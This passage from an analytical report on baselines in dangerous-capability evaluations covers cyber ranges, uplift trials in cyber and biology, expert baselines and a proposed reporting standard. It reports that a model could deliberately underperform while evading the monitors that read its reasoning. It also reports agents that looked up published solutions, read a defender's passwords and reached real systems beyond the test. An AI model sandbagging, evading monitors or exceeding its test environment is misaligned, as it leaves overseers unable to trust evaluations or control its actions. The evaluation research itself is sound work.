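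All nine authors work for one of two companies with an interest in the results. Six are at Alias Robotics, which the alias2-mini model is named after, and three are at CYBER RANGES. The paper recommends small models that organisations can run themselves, and argues that evaluators need ranges with AI defenders. Neither point is necessarily wrong. The choice of what to put in the abstract favours both companies, though the detailed tables include the unflattering results.

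Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult, because better models will improve both attack and defence. This would avoid the ceiling effect, but it creates the same problem as rating a closed pool of language models only against each other. If attackers and defenders improve equally, the success rate stays the same, even though the attackers have become more dangerous to every network that lacks the latest AI defender. Evaluators would need to keep at least one defender unchanged to detect the attackers' improvement.

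Some agents' successes had nothing to do with the network's defences. In a separate training lab, one attacker appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. In another experiment, an attacker read passwords in the defender's instructions because both agents used the same computer. The researchers then moved them to separate machines. Without checks like these, an evaluator could mistake access to solutions or passwords for skill at defeating an active defender.

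### Antivirus software, honeypots and a simulated defender

By contrast, some of AgentCyberRange's eight ranges have antivirus software or honeypots, and in selected ranges an AI agent defends by reacting to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The ranges contain 156 machines in total, only 43 of which are part of an intended route through the network. The attacking agents start from an entry point and try to take over as much of the range as they can, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours.

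The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded at 31.7 percent of these tasks on average, and it solved 43.9 percent at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0 percent after Liu and colleagues excluded 12 trials in which it refused to continue. With specific hints about the weaknesses in each range, the best average was 46.3 percent.

Simple blocking rules often failed to stop the agents. When antivirus software removed one of their tools, they could change it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have led defenders to them in a real attack.

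This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking networks than at avoiding detection. A scripted defence that fails to stop an agent can still produce the information a human defender needs, but this helps only if somebody reads the alerts and acts quickly enough.

The overall score doesn't measure this well. Liu and colleagues award credit when they find proof on a machine that the agent took it over, whether or not the agent set off a honeypot on the way. A noisy agent loses points only if the noise causes a defender to stop it. The 31.7 percent figure also averages results from ranges with different defences, so we can't tell from it how much any of those defences reduced the agents' success. To measure that, the researchers would have to run the same ranges with the defences switched off.

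The agents in this study also failed for reasons unrelated to defence. They wasted many steps on machines with no useful weakness and often failed to search for information that would have helped them. Later models may do better at both. GPT-5.5 is older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so its low scores are a poor guide to how the newest models would perform on the same ranges.

### How well defended real networks are

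An undefended range is a weak baseline for claims about a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but it may be realistic for claims about a small company that rarely installs updates and has nobody to read its alerts.

There seem to be many such organisations. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left UK organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The main victims were organisations that had neglected basic security.

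*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems by accident during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. These cases would be hard to explain if The Last Ones were unrealistically easy.

Attackers can also choose their targets. A criminal who wants money can try many companies and ignore the ones that resist. The imaginary agent from earlier, which has a 5 percent chance of being stopped at each of 32 steps, succeeds 19 percent of the time. If it attacks ten similar networks and the outcomes are independent, it has an 88 percent chance of taking over at least one. Even a low success rate against defended networks could therefore be very worrying when the attacker is free to try many of them.

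A spy who wants one particular laboratory's secrets gains nothing by breaking into weaker networks elsewhere, and a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. A score from an undefended range could therefore greatly overstate the danger to that laboratory.

Zero Energy makes it harder to argue that good security practices alone would solve the problem. Two models got through a network that experts had hardened and that had working endpoint protection. The head start and the missing protections weaken this evidence, and a fully updated network might have stopped the models. But the designers had not planted a way in, and the models found one in all 23 completed runs.

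We know much less about active defenders, because no human security team responded to the attacks in any of these tests. People might notice patterns that an AI defender misses, or they might be asleep when the attack begins. AI defenders could help, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The Opus defender that blocked an attacker within 48 minutes had administrator access to the whole network, so its result shows what an AI defender could do with that access more than what most organisations have now.

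## What weak baselines do to judgements of danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm, or help someone else do it. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Nobody responded to the attacks when models solved The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so we need to know how much danger such a pass implies and how much a failure would have reassured us.

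### Passing and failing an easy test

Suppose that stronger opposition never makes a task easier. Let *s*(*A*, *O*) be model *A*'s chance of success against opposition *O*. If *O*′ is stronger than *O*, then

*s*(*A*, *O*′) ≤ *s*(*A*, *O*).

A model's success rate against weak opposition is an upper limit on its success rate against strong opposition. A model that takes over an undefended network in 2 percent of attempts will take over a defended version at most 2 percent of the time. If it takes over the undefended network 90 percent of the time, its success rate against defenders could be anything from 0 to 90 percent.

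So failing an easy test is good evidence that a model can't do the harder thing, but passing one doesn't establish that it can. To see how lopsided this is, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could break into well-defended networks, and tests it on an undefended one. These numbers are invented:

| Result | Chance if the model has the ability | Chance if it doesn't | Evaluator's new estimate that it has the ability |
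|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Passes | 98% | 40% | 38% |

A failure nearly settles the question. A pass almost doubles the evaluator's estimate, but the model still probably lacks the ability.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 12, including 6 of the 8 easy ones, but 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded from these failures that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one. The first conclusion is well supported, since a complete attack is presumably harder than most of the single challenges the model failed. The second is less certain, because a model that can't complete an attack alone might still help a person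 who can.

### When failure doesn't show inability

Concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability assumes that the model tried its hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. This makes a failure less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra held back in its real tests. In the example above, if models with the ability failed on purpose 30 percent of the time, a model that failed would have a 12 percent chance of having the ability, instead of 0.8 percent.

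Refusals cause a similar problem, because a grader who marks them as wrong answers can underestimate what the model is able to answer. In some of its biology tests, OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. This score is an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong.

The model also needs adequate tools and enough time. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because longer runs, further training or better supporting software might reveal more.

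Finally, stronger opposition must not make the task easier, but occasionally it does. The adversary that beat KataGo loses to novices, and in one cyber-attack experiment the defender's instructions gave the attacker passwords to steal. Such cases are probably uncommon in attacks on networks, but an evaluator can't rule them out without testing against the stronger opposition.

### Which way the error goes

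A weak baseline doesn't always make a model look more dangerous. The direction of the error depends on who or what is weak:

| What is weak | What evaluators are measuring | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The defender | How often an attacking model succeeds | Overstates the model's capability |
| The attacker | How often a safeguard holds | Overstates the safeguard's strength |
| The human experts | Whether the model does better than experts | The model seems to pass experts too early |
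| The control group's tools | How much the model helps people | Overstates the help |
| The skills of the people using the model | How much the model could help people | Understates the help |

Testing a safeguard only against a weak attacker can make a model look safer than it is, because the safeguard may fail against a stronger one.

### Uplift and the control group

The last two rows concern uplift, the gain in people's success at a task from having an AI system. Researchers usually measure it by giving the system to one group and comparing them with a control group that doesn't have it:

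uplift = success rate with the system − success rate of the control group.

The control group is the baseline here, and its tools matter as much as its skill. Suppose 40 percent of people succeed at a task with a new model.

| Control group's tools | Control group's success rate | Success rate with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Web search and an older model | 32% | 40% | 8 points |

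Both figures are correct. The 30 points are the gain over having no tools. The 8 points are closer to what releasing the new model adds, since people who want to do harm can already use a search engine and last year's models. Reporting the 30 points as the effect of the release would overstate it nearly fourfold.

A poorly equipped control group also makes a study much cheaper, because larger differences take fewer participants to detect. Researchers need about 30 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They need about 560 per group to detect the 8-point difference.

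But comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If four successive models each add 8 points, no single comparison looks very alarming, even though the total gain is 32 points. To notice this, an evaluator needs one control group whose tools stay the same from year to year and another with up-to-date tools.

### RAND's trial with people attacking computers

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps people without expert skills to carry out cyber-attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest were in control groups without AI. Participants attempted three attack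 chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence on whether AI helped people finish an attack. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI mainly gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping them at every stage.

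The models' safeguards may have reduced the uplift. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

The failures on the harder chains soon stopped being reassuring. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, whereas people in the original trial had been given chatbots and eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The prompts required no real knowledge of security, and the human supervisors did little more than deal with programs that had stopped responding.

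The models were newer and the agent could act on its own, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Either way, the first trial was evidence of what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, and anyone who used it to judge how hard the challenges were for AI would have been wrong within months.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders. They also point out that tests that cover only attacks leave out the help AI gives defenders. If AI helps both sides, a trial could measure the attackers' uplift perfectly and still overstate the change in how often attacks succeed.

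### Biology in the laboratory and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked on tasks that model the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

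Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, easily small enough to be chance.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 40 percent of people with AI and 19 percent of those without would succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 percent. The tasks turned out to be so hard that the trial had the same weakness as a match against an unbeatable opponent. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

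The AI group did better on easier and more detailed measures. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. Their pooled estimate, made after seeing the results, was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

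This is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because both people and models are likely to improve.

A trial using computer-based tasks had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). We can't work out the uplift in percentage points from this ratio alone, because accuracy could have risen from 2 to 8 percent or from 20 to 83 percent.

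This trial found much more uplift than the laboratory trial. The difference in tasks probably explains more of that gap than the control groups do, since both control groups could use the internet but not AI. A model can often answer a written question outright, but it can't handle a pipette, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than a more skilled user might have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, which would reveal this problem. RAND in effect added the missing AI-alone test when it gave its challenges to Claude Code.

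### What a search engine can already do

A study by Amazon researchers and outside experts shows the value of a well-equipped control group most clearly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used an unreleased model, another used a conventional search engine, and a third planned with the search engine first and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

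The standard for "material" uplift was demanding. The model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the grading scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. Experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD.

| Type of weapon | Instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
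|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

All four weapon types passed the study's 10 percent threshold for expert-level instructions. An evaluator with no control group would have judged the model about equally dangerous for chemical and radiological weapons. Comparing the model with people using a search engine showed a difference between the two.

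"No" in the last column means the result missed a strict standard, but there may still have been some uplift. The non-scientific parts of the chemical plans did improve when people revised them with the model. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' grades are only a forecast of what would have worked.

In response to this result, Amazon trained the model against the problems found in the radiological domain and updated its content filters before wider release. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

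### Human experts as the baseline

Developers often ask whether a model does better than human experts, since a model that does could give a novice expert help. OpenAI used this comparison in four tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could assist novices with biological threats:

| Test | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 56% | 63% |
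| Published laboratory protocols | 19 scientists | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical know-how | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 12 scientists | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but on the practical know-how test it passed only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers.

Three of the thresholds are set at roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. This is more demanding than using the average score, which was only 22 percent for the virologists. But with 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two people could move the threshold noticeably.

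The experts' working conditions matter too. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or use AI. Like the games tester who practised each Atari game for two hours, they may have been far from their best. The result is still striking for people with almost no training in biology, but experts might have done much better with more time and help from a colleague.

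*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, makes its human baseline harder to beat. It recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The better of two attempts may still fall well short of what the best person in the field could do, but it is a much stronger baseline than a rushed attempt by an unprepared expert.

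Those researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That restriction makes sense for comparing AI with unaided people, but a developer worried about AI speeding up research might care more about the gain over scientists who already use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that many danger thresholds refer to human abilities or expert-level work without specifying whether the people have AI.

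Even when a model outscores strong experts on their own questions, that doesn't show it can turn a novice into an expert. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the leading model beat 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions, yet novices with access to the best models of 2025 hardly did better in Hong's laboratory. Unlike experts, novices may not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong answer.

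### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The wording of a threshold can also imply much stronger opposition than the tests include. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity either if it can, with no human help, find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on "hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

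On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra did, the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI released the model two days later. The table sets the main terms of the two conditions beside the tests described in its system card and by Irregular:

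| Wording | Opposition in the tests |
|---|---|
| Many hardened systems | A browser and an operating system in OpenAI's expert-led tests, plus a range of real software and devices in Irregular's |
| No human help | Experts supervised for safety and checked results, but gave Astra no ideas |
| Complete attacks on hardened targets | Simulated attacks with many stages, in which neither company describes an active defender |

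The browser test shows that an evaluation can use a weakened opponent by accident. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. As with AlphaZero and Stockfish, a fairer test upheld the original claim.

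Another of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, was too easy for a different reason. Astra scored 100 percent on this set of known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

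The lack of an active defender matters little for the first condition, because an attacker looking for flaws in a browser can study a copy in private. The evidence is weaker for the word "many" in that condition. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in several widely used products, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But one success was against a browser with its content sandbox switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

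Astra's failure on all seven challenges shows only that its success rate on such challenges is below about 35 percent, by the method used earlier for perfect records. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so neither this result nor Astra's failure against Irregular's "fully hardened" targets contradicts OpenAI's decision.

The second condition is harder to support without a defender, because an attack on an organisation takes place on someone else's network. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent, and it was much worse at avoiding detection than at attacking networks. Either condition is enough for a "Critical" rating, so OpenAI did not need to show that Astra could beat a security team, though someone who read only the word "Critical" might easily think OpenAI had shown this.

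### Whether overstating danger is the safe mistake

Most of the errors in this section make models look more dangerous than they are, and many people would say that this is the right way to be wrong. Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would prevent harm *H* if the model turned out to be dangerous. If *p* is the chance that it is, the safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If an attack would do 100 times as much harm as the precautions against it would, a developer should take those precautions whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. A weak baseline that raises the estimate from 5 to 40 percent would not change that decision. An overestimate causes a mistake only when the true chance is below 1 percent, and that mistake is usually a delay or some unnecessary restrictions, whereas a serious attack may be impossible to undo.

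The speed of progress strengthens this argument. Someone who warned in 2025 that novices could use AI to complete RAND's harder attacks would have been wrong at the time, but right by the following April. When capabilities grow this quickly, warnings that are wrong when made often become true later, and developers need time to build safeguards.

The opposing argument is that false alarms do more harm than they seem to. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including work on defending computers. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra for advanced security work. These restrictions were probably worth it if the model was as capable as OpenAI believed, but otherwise they kept a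 useful tool from defenders for little benefit.

Exaggeration also makes it harder to direct safeguards where they are needed. Without a control group, Amazon might have spread its effort over four types of weapon instead of concentrating on one. People may also stop listening to warnings if many of them are false. In the invented example at the start of this section, 62 percent of the models that passed the easy test would lack the dangerous ability, so a developer who issued a warning after every pass would be wrong more often than right.

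Weak baselines also leave evaluators unable to see danger grow. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests because models' scores had reached the ceiling, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests above for similar reasons. A test that signals danger too early therefore can't show a later increase, when the next model may be far more dangerous.

Overstating capability is not always cautious. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that overestimates can lead to hasty deployment and too much reliance on AI, while underestimates can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety. A hospital would be less safe if it overrated an AI defender because the defender had faced only weak attackers.

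Precaution is a good reason to act on a small chance of disaster, but not to measure that chance badly. A developer can run an easy test first, because it takes few resources and a failure is informative, then apply temporary safeguards to any model that passes while testing it against stronger opponents. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued to test the model. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend keeping early warning signs separate from confirmed findings of risk. A developer who acts on a 1 percent chance of disaster is already being careful, and reporting that chance as 40 percent would only make a later rise to 40 percent harder to notice.

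## Rules for choosing and reporting baseline opponents

Governments, researchers and developers have written a good deal of guidance on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of it concerns the model, the people who might misuse it, and how to publish the results. Much less of it concerns which opponents the model should face in a test.

### What existing documents ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects those companies to test their models.

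Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement most closely related to baselines, in Appendix 3.2. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, and these methods must match what potential misusers could do and how people will use the model. This should stop a developer from testing a model with poor tools and then calling it harmless. But the requirement concerns the attacker's strength and doesn't specify how strong the attacker's opposition must be.

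Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They can therefore sometimes use an easy test, because a model's failure on it can be enough to rule out the risk.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if no qualified evaluator is available, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so a ceiling effect could let a much more dangerous model qualify.

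The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments on the draft by the end of March 2026. Such a benchmark can include a scripted or AI defender, but a test against a live security team is a different kind of exercise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discussed the reliability of agents, which is a separate problem from the strength of their opponents.

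A best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes tests of agents, red-team testing and the interpretation of results from its scope. It refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems that agents raise, and lists reliability, scaffolding and the setup of the test environment as examples, but not opponents.

The most useful document for choosing and reporting baselines is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Five of its 28 criteria concern baselines. A developer that compares its model with people should report how many took part, their qualifications, how it recruited and motivated them, how much time and what resources they had, and how well they scored. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and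 offer another comparison.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions an opponent or a defender, which is reasonable because the standard was written mainly for sets of questions, where nobody is trying to stop the model. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, but an extension would need to cover opponents and defenders. STREAM also deals only with reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion when reporting a badly designed test, as long as readers could see what was wrong with it.

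Developers make only general promises about what they will report. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for a release decision, and Anthropic's commitment to release key information about its evaluations, except for sensitive details. Neither commitment mentions the opposition, though a full account of the scope ought to include it. The closest thing to a stated level of opposition is the word "hardened" in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is loosely defined.

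METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, drew on the EU Code to write an example safety framework for developers. The framework calls for external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test. A developer could hardly show this for an undefended cyber range without discussing defenders, but would have to infer the need to discuss them from the general principle.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director told a US congressional committee in June 2026 that scores on many public cyber benchmarks were close to the maximum, and recommended harder tests based on realistic threats. The example tasks in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) are all things an attacker does, such as finding flaws and keeping access to a network, and the recommendations on testing do not mention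 defenders.

### A candidate standard

The table lists eight rules for choosing and reporting baseline opponents. The middle column gives the closest STREAM criteria. The last column is inferred from cases such as KataGo, AlphaZero and Zero Energy, and has no official standing.

| Rule | What McCaslin and colleagues ask for | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Name the adversary | The type of misuser, the method of misuse and the AI abilities that would help | The target and how well it is defended |
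| Use a graded series of opponents | Scores that would rule an ability in or out | Opponents from a trivial one to the strongest available, with at least one anchor |
| Test with and without opposition | Results under other important conditions, or a statement that there are none | Opposition as one of those conditions |
| Search for a best response | How hard testers tried to get round the model's safeguards | The same information about attempts to exploit the agent |
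| Let opponents adapt | Nothing similar | Practice against the agent, with results from before and after |
| Describe the opponents | Time, resources and motivation of people in a human baseline | The same for every opponent, plus software versions and settings |
| Fix the number of trials | The number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether score thresholds came first | A number of runs, or a rule for stopping, chosen before the test |
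| Match the conclusion to the opposition | Conclusions linked to the evidence | The opposition in the same sentence as the result |

An evaluator running a cyber-attack test needs to describe both the attacker and the target. McCaslin and colleagues describe an example attacker from their own field as a small group of novices with about $15,000. The target description could be just as short. Testing on an undefended range would be justified if the target were "small companies that nobody monitors", but not if it were "a laboratory with a security team on duty all night".

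For attacks on a network, the series of opponents could start with no defence, then add automated blocking, a fixed AI defender and finally a professional security team. An anchor is harder to find than in chess, because defenders don't have ratings. Evaluators could hire professional human attackers to try the same network under the same conditions. If they get past the AI defender in half of their attempts, readers have some idea of what it means for a model to do the same.

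An anchor would also guard against what McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting", where a model's worrying level of ability goes unnoticed because the models it is compared with keep getting better. The same thing can happen in a closed pool.

An evaluator measuring a defender's effect should change only the defender and keep the network, the agent's starting access and its time limit the same. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 90 percent without a defender and 50 percent with one. The evaluator would need about 20 attempts under each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the defender reduced the rate only to 70 percent, the evaluator would need about 60 attempts under each.

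### Giving the opponents a fair chance

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an invented example of good reporting in which a team spent 240 person-hours over six weeks developing ways round a model's safeguards. A report on an attacking agent could describe the search for its weaknesses in similar detail, stating for example that three defenders spent 100 hours studying records of its earlier attacks and looking for habits they could exploit.

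The claim determines which side should get this extra effort, because strengthening the wrong side would make the claim easier to support. If a developer claims that a model can defeat security teams, the defenders should get time to study the model. If the developer claims that a safeguard will hold, the attackers should get the time instead.

Real defenders often won't know which model is attacking them, so results measured after defenders have practiced against the agent may understate its chances in a first attack. Reporting results from both before and after practice solves this problem, because the earlier result shows how the agent does against defenders who have never met it. The difference between the two shows how much of its success depends on surprise.

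The defenders might also memorize the test network, just as an agent can memorize a scripted opponent. An evaluator could avoid this by giving them records of attacks on one network and testing them on another.

A report should describe opponents in enough detail for a reader to spot a handicap. For a program, it should give the version, settings, hardware and time limits. For people, it should give their experience, pay, tools and working hours, and say whether they knew an attack was coming. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good practice in which the evaluator pays experts $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and reports how hard the experts thought they had tried.

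### How many trials, and when to stop

An evaluator who can stop at any time can inflate a result without meaning to. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of winning each game against some opponent. The evaluator runs one game and stops if the agent wins, but runs a second if it loses. The reported win rate is 100 percent half the time, 50 percent a quarter of the time, and zero a quarter of the time. The average reported win rate is therefore 62.5 percent, although the agent's true win rate is 50 percent.

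Rubin avoided this in the card-game match by fixing the number of games beforehand. Evaluators can also choose a stopping rule in advance, which may save money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a free tool for this, optstop, which it says continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping because an estimate is precise distorts the result much less than stopping because the result looks good.

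The number of trials needed depends on the claim. By the method used earlier for perfect records, an agent that fails all 10 trials may still have a success rate as high as 26 percent. Bounding the rate below 5 percent requires 59 failures in a row, and bounding it below 1 percent requires 299.

Better statistical methods can extract more information from the same trials. NIST used generalised linear mixed models to analyse the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can account for differences in difficulty between questions, and probably between opponents too, though an evaluator would need results against quite a few opponents.

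### Rewriting an invented report

Suppose a developer publishes this claim: "Our model can take over corporate networks on its own, and it outperforms human experts. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on our cyber range." Each part of the claim leaves something out:

| Wording | Missing fact |
|---|---|
| "corporate networks" | The range was one simulated network of 25 machines |
| "take over" | The model started with an employee's login |
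| "on its own" | Nobody helped the model, but nobody opposed it either, and its attacks set off alerts that no one read |
| "outperforms human experts" | Four of the company's engineers had three hours each, while the model had 20 |
| "9 of 10 attempts" | There were 14 attempts, and the developer dropped four failures after seeing them |

The last omission produces a false score rather than a weak baseline. If the developer could not point to a technical cause for the four failures, the correct result was 9 of 14, or 64 percent.

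The developer then sets the number of attempts and repeats the test under the candidate standard. A three-person security team is expensive, so it takes part in only six attempts.

| Opposition | Successful attacks | 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 | 41 to 85 percent |
| Automated blocking | 9 of 20 | 23 to 68 percent |
| Fixed AI defender | 3 of 20 | 3 to 38 percent |
| Three-person security team | 0 of 6 | below 39 percent |

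The AI defender clearly made a difference, but chance could easily explain the smaller drop with automated blocking. The human team also helped, since an agent that succeeds 65 percent of the time would almost never fail six times in a row. But we can't tell whether the team was better than the AI defender, because an agent with a true success rate of 15 percent would still have about a 38 percent chance of failing all six attempts.

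The developer could now write: "Starting with an employee's login, our model took over an undefended simulated network of 25 machines in 13 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 3 of 20 against a fixed AI defender and in none of 6 against a three-person security team. Its true success rate against such a team could still be as high as 39 percent. We did not test whether it could break in from outside, or compare it with well-prepared human attackers."

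The new version is longer and less exciting, but more useful to nearly every reader. The first sentence should worry the owner of a small company with no security staff. A bank can see from the second and third that six attempts are too few to be very reassuring.

### Whether evaluators can afford it

The obvious objection to these rules is the money and labor they require. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per attempt, so the 59 attempts needed to show that a success rate is below 5 percent would cost about $10,000, a small sum for a leading developer. But if three people defended the network throughout every 15-hour attempt, they would work about 2,700 hours in total, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

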